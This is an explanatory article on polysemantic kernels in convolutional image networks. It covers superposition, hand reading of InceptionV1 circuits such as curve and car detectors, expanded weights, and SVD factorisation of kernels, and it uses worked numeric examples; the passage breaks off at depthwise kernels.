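# Splitting Polysemantic Convolutional Kernels into Interpretable Parts

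## What a convolutional kernel computes and how it comes to have several meanings

A convolutional neural network is a model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector is a kernel, a block of numbers (the weights) that training adjusts. Researchers who study how these networks work would like to label each kernel with what it detects, such as an edge, a wheel or a dog's head. Many kernels have no single such label. One kernel may respond strongly to both dogs and cars, and researchers call such a kernel, or its output, polysemantic. Several groups have tried to split polysemantic kernels into parts with one meaning each, and their methods all start from the arithmetic of a convolution.

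### From pixels to channels

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each grid is a channel. A kernel covers a small window of the grid and all the channels at once, so its size is height × width × number of input channels. With the window at one position, the network multiplies every value under it by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the pre-activation:

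z(x, y) = b + Σ w(i, j, c) · a(x + i, y + j, c)

Here i and j run over the positions in the window and c runs over the input channels. A nonlinear function then acts on the sum. Usually it is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The network repeats this with the window at every position, and the resulting grid is one output channel. A layer with 256 kernels therefore produces 256 channels, and these are the input of the next layer. (Many networks also apply batch normalisation before the ReLU. After training it only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so one can fold it into the weights and the bias.)

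A 1×1 kernel covers a single position and has one weight per input channel. With 256 input channels, a 3×3 kernel has 2,304 weights and a 5×5 kernel has 6,400. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, explains how to read these weights. In a 5×5 convolution, the weights that link one earlier channel to one later channel form a 5×5 grid. Activity in the earlier channel excites the later channel at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

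The receptive field of a channel is the region of the original image that can affect one of its values. It grows with depth. One 3×3 layer covers 3×3 pixels, two cover 5×5, and three cover 7×7, and layers that move the window in larger steps make it grow faster. Deep in the network, a kernel with a tiny window can respond to a whole dog's head because its inputs are channels for things like fur and snouts rather than colours.

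Papers also call a kernel a filter. They use "channel", "unit" and "neuron" more or less interchangeably for its output, although a neuron is strictly the value at one position.

### What counts as several meanings

Olah and colleagues define a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, meaning separate underlying facts about the image. They contrast it with a pure feature, now more commonly called monosemantic. A channel that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because one concept covers both cases. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on multifaceted neurons, and adds that neuroscientists know the phenomenon in brains as mixed selectivity.

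Whether two concepts are related is partly a matter of judgment. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a rough test for a hidden shared property, using a unit of InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. If the shared property were sleekness, the unit should also respond to snakes and ferrets, and according to the site it does not. The test can exclude only properties that somebody has thought of, so it makes a shared concept less likely but does not rule one out.

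Polysemantic channels are a nuisance mainly because they make the connections between channels hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately.

### A kernel for dogs and cars

Suppose a 1×1 kernel has zero bias and five input channels, which respond to fur, snouts, wheels, windows and contrast. One patch of an image shows a dog and another shows a car.

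| Input channel | Weight | Dog patch: value | Dog patch: contribution | Car patch: value | Car patch: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Snout | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Window | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contrast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-activation | | | 5 | | 5 |

Both patches give 5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A later layer that receives only this channel therefore gets the same input for the dog and the car.

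The contribution columns distinguish the dog from the car. For one input, the contribution vector lists how much each channel of the previous layer added to the channel under study. Each entry is weight times value for a 1×1 kernel, or the sum of those products over the window for a larger one. The dog's vector is (2, 2, 0, 0, 1) and the car's is (0, 0, 2, 2, 1). Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Both vectors here have length 3 and overlap only in the entry for contrast, so their similarity is 1/9. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) builds a splitting method on the observation that different concepts in one channel come with different patterns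 of activity in the previous layer.

A low similarity does not prove that two meanings are unrelated. Suppose a patch of the dog's back has the values (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a close-up of its nose has (0, 2, 0, 0, 1). The kernel gives 5 for each. Their contribution vectors are (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0, which is lower than that of the dog and the car, even though both patches show the same dog. The vector is also only as readable as the channels it lists. If the "snout" channel also responds to the wing mirrors of cars, part of the mixture is already present in the layer below, and the vector does not separate it.

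### Superposition

Polysemanticity is observed in a single channel, whereas superposition is a claim about a whole layer. The values of all the channels at one position form a vector. When a feature such as fur is present, it adds a pattern to this vector, called the feature's direction. A layer with m channels can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy. Without this condition, the definition would include layers that mix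 features too thoroughly for any decoder to recover them.

Their smallest example stores two features in one number. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability p, and the network stores the first minus the second. Applying a ReLU to this number recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. The decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at p = 5% and rises as the features get rarer. A linear decoder recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

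The overlap between features can also be small. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m, a classical bound that Shi and colleagues restate. With 512 features in 256 channels, the bound is 512. This total is spread over more than 260,000 ordered pairs, so the typical inner product need be no larger than about 0.04.

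The term goes back to *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 whose signal the next layer spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. They suggested that this saves channels and is possible because dogs and cars seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately by training small networks to compress 20 artificial features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were always present, but stored more than five when they were mostly absent. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs with opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

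*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off as dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. This is 1 if its direction is at right angles to all others, and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair. In the paper's toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a dimension each, lets less important ones share, and ignores the least important. Sharing becomes more common when features are sparser or have higher kurtosis, meaning their values are mostly near the average with occasional extremes.

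### Polysemantic channels without superposition

Features can also be misaligned with the channels even when there are enough channels for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each in its own channel, and rotate their directions by 45°. The first channel's pre-activation becomes (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (f₂ − f₁)/√2. Each channel now depends on both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation recovers both features.

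In a convolutional layer, such a rotation can lose information because the ReLU acts on each channel separately. The feature values (2, 0) give the rotated channels 1.41 and −1.41, which the ReLU turns into 1.41 and 0. The values (1, 1) also give 1.41 and 0, so two different inputs produce the same output. This is one way to see why Elhage and colleagues expect layers with such a function to have a privileged basis, meaning that features have a reason to align with the channel axes, though they add that this alignment isn't guaranteed. Hesse and colleagues name both crowding and misalignment as possible sources of polysemantic channels in convolutional networks.

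Polysemantic channels may also be an accident of training. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, note that because training begins with random weights, each feature happens to correlate best with some channel. Training strengthens that correlation. If the same channel correlates best with both dogs and airplanes, it can end up representing both. The chance that two given features collide is 1/m for m channels, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 256 features and 1,024 channels, four times as many as needed, one expects about 32 collisions. In the toy model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, a collision lasts only if the two features use the channel with opposite signs, which about half of them do. Adding channels is an inefficient way to remove collisions, since they disappear only when the number of channels approaches the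 square of the number of features.

Two properties of that model limit what can be inferred from it about image classifiers. It includes a penalty on activations that pushes each feature into a single channel, and according to the report, this kind of penalty is uncommon in practice. Its training data also never contain two features at once. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features did occur together. One author replied that unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that the question needs an experiment.

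A list of the things that excite a channel does not reveal which of these causes is at work. Shi and colleagues point out that neuron labels in general do not establish how many features a layer holds or what directions those features have. The cause affects how a kernel can be split. If the features are only misaligned with the channels, a change of axes separates them. If there are more features than channels, no rotation can separate them, and one has to add channels or tolerate overlap. For accidental mixtures, *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes splitting the channel by copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, slightly perturbing their incoming weights, and continuing training in the hope that the copies diverge. The paper does not test this proposal.

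### Adding kernels up

The weights of the dog-and-car kernel, (1, 2, 2, 1, 1), are the sum of a dog part, (1, 2, 0, 0, ½), and a car part, (0, 0, 2, 1, ½). On the dog patch, the dog part gives 4½ and the car part gives ½, which add up to the original pre-activation of 5. The outputs of the parts add up to the original pre-activation for every input, because a pre-activation is a weighted sum and (u + v) · a = u · a + v · a. The same is true for kernels of any size and any number of parts, as long as the biases of the parts add up to the original bias.

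After the ReLU, the parts' outputs generally no longer add up to the kernel's output. If two parts have pre-activations 3 and −2, their sum is 1, and the ReLU of 1 is 1. If each part passes through its own ReLU instead, the values are 3 and 0, which total 3. Unless the parts have the same sign, in which case the total is correct, it is always too high by the smaller of their two absolute values (here 2).

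The dog-and-car split gives the correct total even with a separate ReLU for each part because it contains no negative numbers. The same kernel can also be split into (1, 2, −1, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 3, 1, ½), where wheels reduce the dog part's output. On the car patch, these parts give −½ and 5½, which still add up to 5, but applying a ReLU to each part first makes the total 5½. A lossless split, which leaves the network's outputs exactly unchanged, must therefore sum the parts before the ReLU or otherwise correct for the excess. A kernel has infinitely many such decompositions, and all of them preserve the pre-activation, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which one separates dogs from cars.

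### Weights, activations or images

Splitting a kernel can mean dividing its weights, the activations of its layer, or the images that activate it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Dividing the weights, as above, produces real new channels that one can visualise, edit or delete. Hesse and colleagues call this an explicit disentanglement. Weights that serve both meanings are harder to divide. Each part received half of the toy kernel's contrast weight, so the dog part still gives ½ on cars. If each part had received the whole weight, it would have given the original 5 on its own patch but also 1 on the other, and the two parts would have summed to 6 on each patch.

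Dividing the images does not change the network. One collects the patches on which the channel responds and groups them, for example by their contribution vectors, so that each response is labelled dog or car. The split is virtual because there is still one channel with one output. Hesse and colleagues object that standard tools such as feature visualisation therefore have no separate dog channel to work on.

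Dividing the activations means describing the layer's whole vector as a sum of directions. This is typically done with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites polysemantic neurons as the reason the field increasingly analyzes features in activation space instead of single neurons. Because the dictionary describes the whole layer, it does not directly answer a question about one particular kernel. The rebuilt activations also only approximate the original ones.

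### Seeing what excites a channel

All of these methods need a way to find out what a channel responds to. The simpler of the two standard ways is to run a dataset through the network and look at the top-activating images, which are the ones the channel responds to most strongly. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting units, collects the k strongest instances for each unit. In a convolutional network, an instance is one location in one image.

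When a channel has two meanings, the top of the list may show only one of them. Suppose dog patches drive the toy kernel as high as 12 and car patches only as high as 6. If the dataset holds more than k dog patches above 6, the top k contain no cars. This is a realistic concern with ImageNet, the photo collection used to train most of the networks in this field, because about a hundred of its categories are dog breeds. A larger k helps, and *DUNE* notes that it may bring in more concepts along with weaker activations. The top of the list can also mislead when patches contain both concepts. A patch with a dog at a car window, (2, 1, 1, 2, 1), scores 9 on the toy kernel, while a dog or a car alone scores 5. A few such patches at the top of the list would suggest that the kernel detects dogs in cars.

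The other method, feature visualisation, generates an image that strongly activates the channel. An optimiser starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the channel's activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the advantage over dataset images is that the result separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of wheels usually include road, for example, but an optimised image doesn't have to include road unless the kernel responds to it. Without constraints, however, the optimiser produces high-frequency noise that activates the channel but doesn't look like anything recognisable. The article therefore discusses ways to keep the image natural, such as penalising fine-grained variation or applying small random shifts and rotations between steps.

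According to Hesse and colleagues, a visualisation of a polysemantic channel can go wrong by showing only one of the concepts or by blending both. The toy kernel can do either, depending on the constraint. The dog and car patches both have length √6. Among all inputs of that length, the one with the highest pre-activation, about 8.1, is proportional to the weights themselves. It blends snout and wheel equally and matches no real object. If instead the input values may add up to no more than 4, a limit both patches meet, the pre-activation is highest when the whole total goes to the largest weights. An input with only snouts then scores 8, as does one with only wheels. An optimiser can stop at either one, depending on where it started, and the picture would then show only one of the two concepts.

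One remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimise several images at once, with an objective that favours differences between them. For InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. According to the article, favouring differences can also introduce details unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes.

A high activation does not guarantee a readable image either. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimised images for individual channels in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and showed two examples. The activations reached 14.3 and 11.7, against normal ranges of 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5, but the first channel's images were a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers, and the second's were butterfly-like shapes or plain noise. The paper attributes this to polysemanticity. That may not be right for the first channel, because the dataset images that activated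 it most were all of animals, and "animal" might be a single concept.

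## Reading the kernels of InceptionV1 by hand

In March 2020, the online journal Distill began the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1. The network has around 10,000 channels, and the contributors planned to go through them one by one to find out what each responds to and how its weights produce that response. They called a group of linked channels, together with the weights between them, a circuit. They worked largely by eye, drawing the weights between two channels as a small grid beside feature visualisations of both. According to *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), this combination gives a strong visual intuition for how simple features combine into complex ones.

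### Car windows above wheels

A channel's name in the thread gives its layer and number, so 4c:447 is channel 447 of layer mixed4c. This channel detects cars. Its main inputs include three channels of the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491, which between them detect car windows, wheels and bodies. Olah and colleagues read from the weights that the kernel responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom.

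A simplified kernel with invented numbers shows why the positions matter. Suppose a 3×3 kernel's weights for the window channel are 1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom, and its weights for the wheel channel are the reverse. If the window channel is 1 at all three top positions, the wheel channel is 1 at the two bottom corners, and both are 0 elsewhere, the pre-activation is 3 + 2 = 5. Turning the patch upside down changes this to −5, which the ReLU sets to zero, even though the same parts are present. A list of the strongest input channels would not show this difference.

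The same kind of reading helped explain a dog detector that responds to heads facing either way. Over several layers, Olah and colleagues found separate channels for heads facing left and heads facing right, with negative weights between the two groups. A later channel has positive weights from both, and the two excited regions extend from the centre in different directions so that the snouts end up in the same place. These two groups of inputs belong to one concept, whereas in a polysemantic kernel one would hope to find groups that belong to different concepts, such as dogs and cars.

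The next layer, mixed4d, makes this harder because the car signal spreads over the dog channels mentioned in the first section. Olah and colleagues show three of them, 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417, and conclude that polysemantic channels are in some sense deliberate. The network had already separated cars from dogs in one layer and combined them in the next, so the mixture cannot come from difficulty distinguishing them. This is a good argument against that explanation, but it leaves open whether training favoured the mixture because it saves channels, or whether the car signal ended up in these channels by accident, as in the account by Lecomte and colleagues.

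Unit 4e:55, the cat-and-car unit from the first section, is one layer further on and responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The evidence for these three meanings comes from images. The feature visualisation contains a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues do not present a reading of the unit's kernel, which would be harder to read than the kernel of 4c:447 because its inputs come from mixed4d, where a channel labelled "dog" may also carry the car signal. They hoped that researchers might one day "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks without such neurons.

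### Fitting a kernel on a page

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the tools behind these readings. The simplest is to draw each slice, the k×k grid of weights for one input channel, as a small picture. A first-layer kernel has only three slices, for red, green and blue, which together form a single colour image. Deeper kernels have hundreds, and the researchers generally looked at those with the largest weights.

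To see all the slices at once, they compressed them. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. With three patterns, it approximates the weights of a kernel as

w(i, j, c) ≈ p₁(i, j) · f₁(c) + p₂(i, j) · f₂(c) + p₃(i, j) · f₃(c)

Each p is a k×k map of positions, and each f is a list with one number per input channel. Ordinary NMF allows no negative numbers, so it cannot reproduce negative weights. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version, which requires only the maps or only the lists to be non-negative. They then overlay the three maps in red, green and blue. For a 5×5 kernel with 512 input channels, the approximation replaces 12,800 weights with 3 × (25 + 512) = 1,611 numbers, and the picture shows the 75 that make up the maps.

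This works well when kernels share patterns. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Voss and colleagues factorised the weights of six of these detectors together and found that two patterns, one made of channels for fine detail and one of channels for smooth areas, accounted for much of what the kernels do. The kernels differ mainly in where each pattern lies.

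The method is less suited to separating meanings, because it groups input channels by where their weights lie. Singular value decomposition, a related method without the restriction on signs, does the same. If a kernel responds both to dog heads above dog legs and to car windows above wheels, heads and windows could end up in one pattern and legs and wheels in the other, so each pattern would mix dogs with cars. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns can be polysemantic and that a pattern no longer corresponds to a single channel with its own ReLU. Each kernel also gets its own set of patterns, which makes it hard to combine the readings of several kernels into an account of the whole network.

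Another view keeps the positions separate and combines the channels. The weights at one position form a vector with one entry per input channel, and feature visualisation can generate an image for that vector. For a car detector, this gives a grid of small images, with window-like shapes above wheel-like ones. Voss and colleagues warn that this view fails when one position responds to several very different things. The dog-and-car kernel from the first section has only one position, so a single image would have to represent both snouts and wheels.

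### Expanded weights

Many of the weights that the articles show are not stored anywhere in the network. To save computation, InceptionV1 often places a 1×1 convolution, called a bottleneck, before a 3×3 or 5×5 one to reduce the number of channels. A bottleneck channel carries information from many input channels, so it is often polysemantic, and the weights that lead from it are hard to interpret. The researchers therefore multiplied the two sets of weights together. If u(m, c) is the weight from input channel c to bottleneck channel m, and w(i, j, m) is the weight of the larger kernel, the expanded weight is

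W(i, j, c) = Σ w(i, j, m) · u(m, c)

where the sum runs over all bottleneck channels m. Suppose there are 512 input channels and 24 bottleneck channels. A 5×5 kernel then has 600 weights of its own and 12,800 expanded ones. There are more numbers to look at, but each refers to a channel of the wider layer, where labels are easier to find.

The same calculation can span full layers. The grid then grows too, so a 3×3 kernel on top of another gives a 5×5 grid. Channel 3b:208, for example, detects black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs come from channels that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights one layer further back show the combined effect more simply, as a response to the absence of colour in the centre.

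The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two layers, so it is exact only for inputs that leave every intermediate channel positive. The error can be large. Suppose two intermediate channels compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and the kernel adds them. The result is |a − b|, which is 3 when a is 5 and b is 2. But the expanded weight of a is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight of b is also 0, as if neither input had any effect.

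Voss and colleagues found a case like this in 3b:345, a boundary detector that responds to an edge whichever side has the fine detail. A channel two layers back, conv2d2:89, strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed 3b:345. It excites some and inhibits others, and these effects cancel out in the expanded weights. The same error can occur with polysemantic kernels, since one earlier channel can count in favour of one meaning and against another.

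The article suggests measuring the effect of one channel on another for a particular image, finding the largest possible effect, or factorising the effects over many images. In the example with a and b, the effect of a is +1 when a is larger and −1 when b is larger. Looking at individual inputs reveals this change of sign, which the expanded weight hides, but the reading is then no longer based on the weights alone.

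### Curve detectors

Hand reading worked best on the curve detectors in mixed3b, a family of ten channels that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their main inputs are detectors for lines and for simpler curves. Olah and colleagues show the 5×5 expanded weights between a simple curve detector and a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them, so the kernel adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that path. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Across the family, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation.

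If this account is right, it should be possible to write a curve detector's weights from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), they first labelled the channels of the first five convolutional layers, sorted them into families and traced the connections. They then built an artificial network by hand, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that a program generated its weights. When they tested the artificial and natural networks on synthetic curves, the artificial detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. This is better evidence than a label that fits the top-activating images, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced different responses. However, the match is only approximate, and Olah and colleagues mention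 many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

Ruling out a second meaning is harder. Olah and colleagues claim only that any other stimulus for these channels must be rare or cause weaker activations. For one detector, 3b:379, a member of the group sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that activated the channel strongly nearly always contained a curve. But strong activations are rare, and when the group weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, images with clear or imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the channel's average output. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise. There is some support for labelling errors, since a closer look at several images labelled "unrelated" revealed faint curves.

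The curve detectors were also a favourable case for reading by hand because they lie close to the image, their inputs already had labels, and a single rule, rotated to each orientation, covers the whole family. The rule does not seem specific to InceptionV1, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to simple curves to more complex ones in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture.

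The thread treated each channel as a detector in its own right, but Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both the channels and the autoencoder features give a fractured view of one continuous structure. Its method represents curves of every orientation with a single multidimensional block. If that is right, the more natural unit is the whole family of curve detectors, and a channel with a clear meaning may still be only one part of a feature.

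### Why the work grows with the kernel

The table compares a typical kernel from a first layer with three that occur deeper in networks.

| Size of kernel | Weights | Slices | Weights per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7×3 | 147 | 3 | 49 |
| 5×5×256 | 6,400 | 256 | 25 |
| 3×3×512 | 4,608 | 512 | 9 |
| 1×1×2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 1 |

The 3×3×512 kernel has about 31 times as many weights as the first-layer kernel, but 171 times as many slices. A layer with 512 such kernels has 262,144 slices. Looking at each slice for ten seconds would take 728 hours.

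The slices also become less informative. A 7×7 slice can show an edge or a stripe, while a 1×1 slice is a single number with no spatial pattern. Even large kernels can lose their distinctive patterns near the end of a network. Voss and colleagues found that in models that average each channel over the whole image after the last convolution, the kernels of the last few layers all show horizontal bands.

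A more basic difficulty is that a slice from a deep layer can't be interpreted until one knows what its input channel responds to. In the first layer, the input channels are known to be red, green and blue. In mixed4c, a slice with positive weights along the top shows only that something at the top excites the kernel. To learn that it is a car window, one has to identify the input channel, and that channel's own kernel has unlabelled inputs too.

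Feature visualisation is a shortcut because it gives a picture of every channel without the need to read earlier weights. But the picture of a polysemantic channel may show only one of its meanings, and that mistake then carries over into the reading of every later kernel. Checking more thoroughly takes time. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months, although they say they understood the basics at first glance.

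Polysemantic inputs can make correct weights look like nonsense. Suppose three input channels are all labeled "dog", but the first two also respond to cars. A kernel has the weights 1, 1 and −2. On a dog patch, all three channels have the value 1, so the pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. On a car patch, the first two channels have the value 1 and the third has the value 0, so the pre-activation is 2. The kernel is a car detector, but someone relying on the labels would conclude that it compares different kinds of dog. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle in language models, where each neuron contributes to several features and its contribution depends on the context, so its weights have no single interpretation.

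Leaving out the small weights, as the researchers generally did, is also risky, because together they can matter as much as the large ones. Imagine a 3×3×512 kernel with 8 weights of 0.5 and 4,600 weights of 0.01. On some patch, the inputs to the 8 large weights and to a tenth of the small ones are 1, and all others are 0. The large weights contribute 4. The 460 active small weights contribute 4.6 if they are all positive, but typically only about 0.2 in either direction if their signs are random. The effect of the small weights therefore depends on whether their signs fit a pattern in the inputs, which can't be judged from their individual sizes.

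Superposition can produce patterns of this kind. If a feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 channels, and a kernel has a weight of 0.1 on each of them, the feature contributes 1 to the kernel's output, as much as a single channel with a value of 1 and a weight of 1. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small weights matter, but they suspect they could be important because polysemantic neurons exist.

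They saw some hope in sparse networks, which have few nonzero weights, but considered it speculative whether findings from such networks would apply to ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have since trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they isolated for several simple tasks often contained neurons that match natural concepts, with a few easily interpreted connections between them. This makes hand reading more practical for models trained this way, but it does not provide a way to read an existing dense kernel.

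## Factorising the weights without looking at images

Voss and colleagues factorised weights to visualise them. Other researchers have used similar algebra to split a kernel or layer into parts, hoping that each part will have a simpler meaning than the whole. The factorisation itself requires no images, but researchers usually need them afterwards to find out what the parts respond to.

### Separable kernels

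A kernel with one input channel has a single k×k grid of weights. The kernel is separable, or rank-one, if this grid is a column of numbers times a row, so that w(i, j) = p(i) · q(j). For example, the column u = (1, 2, 1) times the row v = (−1, 0, 1) gives the kernel uvᵀ, with rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). This kernel detects vertical edges by subtracting the values on the left from those on the right, so it gives 0 on a uniform area and a large number where a dark area meets a bright one to its right. Swapping the column and the row gives vuᵀ, which detects horizontal edges.

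Most grids are not separable, but every grid is a sum of separable ones. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds a sum of this kind:

M = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each column a and each row b has unit length. The columns are at right angles to each other, and so are the rows. The singular values s give the sizes of the pieces, from largest to smallest. A 3×3 grid needs at most three pieces. The sum of the first few is as close to the original as any sum of that many separable pieces can be, which makes SVD useful for compression.

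We can test whether the pieces are also meaningful by adding the two edge kernels together. The sum has the rows (−2, −2, 0), (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). SVD can return the vertical and horizontal edges, because u and v are at right angles. But u has length √6 and v has length √2, so both pieces have the same singular value, √12 (about 3.46). When singular values are equal, SVD has no unique answer. The table shows the two edges beside another equally correct pair.

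| Row | Vertical edge | Horizontal edge | Diagonal piece 1 | Diagonal piece 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1, 0, 1 | −1, −2, −1 | 0.15, −0.42, −0.58 | −2.15, −1.58, 0.58 |
| Middle | −2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.42, 1.15, 1.58 | −1.58, −1.15, 0.42 |
| Bottom | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | −0.58, 1.58, 2.15 | 0.58, 0.42, −0.15 |

The first diagonal piece has its large positive weights at the lower right, and the second has its large negative weights at the upper left. On a patch where every value is 1, each edge kernel gives 0, but the diagonal pieces give 4.62 and −4.62, so they respond to plain brightness and their responses cancel only when added. Infinitely many other pairs are also valid.

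An exact tie between singular values is unlikely in trained weights. If the vertical edge were 10% stronger, the singular values would be 3.81 and 3.46, and SVD would return the two edges. But when the singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the pieces a lot.

SVD can also miss a meaningful split when there is no tie. The kernel uuᵀ, with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), blurs an image. Adding the vertical edge kernel uvᵀ gives uuᵀ + uvᵀ = u(u + v)ᵀ, which is the column (1, 2, 1) times the row (0, 2, 2). The sum is separable, so SVD returns it as a single piece even though it combines a blur and an edge detector.

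### The SVD of a whole layer

The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array of d kernels, each with c input channels and k×k positions. SVD applies to matrices, so the array must first be flattened into one. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) write each kernel as one row, so a layer with 256 kernels of size 3×3×128 becomes a matrix with 256 rows and 1,152 columns. Each component of its SVD consists of a pattern with the shape of a kernel, a singular value, and a list of 256 strengths, one for each output channel.

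This factorisation exactly reproduces the layer's pre-activations, without the biases, in three steps. The layer's input is convolved with the patterns, each result is multiplied by its singular value, and then a 1×1 convolution mixes the results according to the strengths.

Another common arrangement uses a separate row for each kernel at each position in the image. For the second layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Praggastis and colleagues count about 3.2 million singular values with that arrangement and 64 with theirs. They also used the singular values to calculate a score that earlier work had linked to a network's accuracy. Across three families of networks, the score predicted accuracy better with their arrangement. This supports their choice, but it does not show that each pattern has a single meaning.

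They used images to interpret the patterns. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they called a pattern significant for a digit if its average signal exceeded a threshold in at least 75% of the test images of that digit. Ten patterns in the second convolutional layer were significant for at least one digit. Some were significant for every digit, and two others responded to large black regions. In VGG-16, they noticed softer edges in the feature visualisations for living things than in those for vehicles. These examples are illustrations, and the paper does not test whether the patterns are more monosemantic than the channels. It cites a finding by Bau and colleagues that directions close to the channel axes are more meaningful than random ones.

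SVD cannot split a kernel taken alone, because a single kernel is one row of the table and the SVD of one row is just that row. Applied to the whole layer, SVD does express the kernel as a sum of patterns, but these are the patterns that best fit the layer as a whole.

Suppose a layer has four input channels, for fur, snouts, wheels and windows, and two 1×1 kernels. Kernel A has the weights (1, 2, 2, 1) and responds to dogs and cars. Kernel B has the weights (1, 2, 0, 0) and responds only to dogs. Ideally, factorising the weights would give a dog pattern, (1, 2, 0, 0), and a car pattern, (0, 0, 2, 1). Instead, the first SVD pattern is (0.38, 0.76, 0.47, 0.24), which mixes dogs and cars. The second is (−0.24, −0.47, 0.76, 0.38), a car detector that dogs inhibit. The singular values are 3.62 and 1.38, so the mixing does not come from a tie between them. The first pattern accounts for as much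 of the weights as any single pattern can, and because kernel A contains both concepts, a mixture accounts for more than either concept alone.

### Depthwise kernels

Some newer networks split a convolution into two layers. A depthwise convolution applies a separate k×k kernel to each input channel, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels with 1×1 kernels. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) found that trained depthwise kernels are surprisingly alike, even deep in the network.

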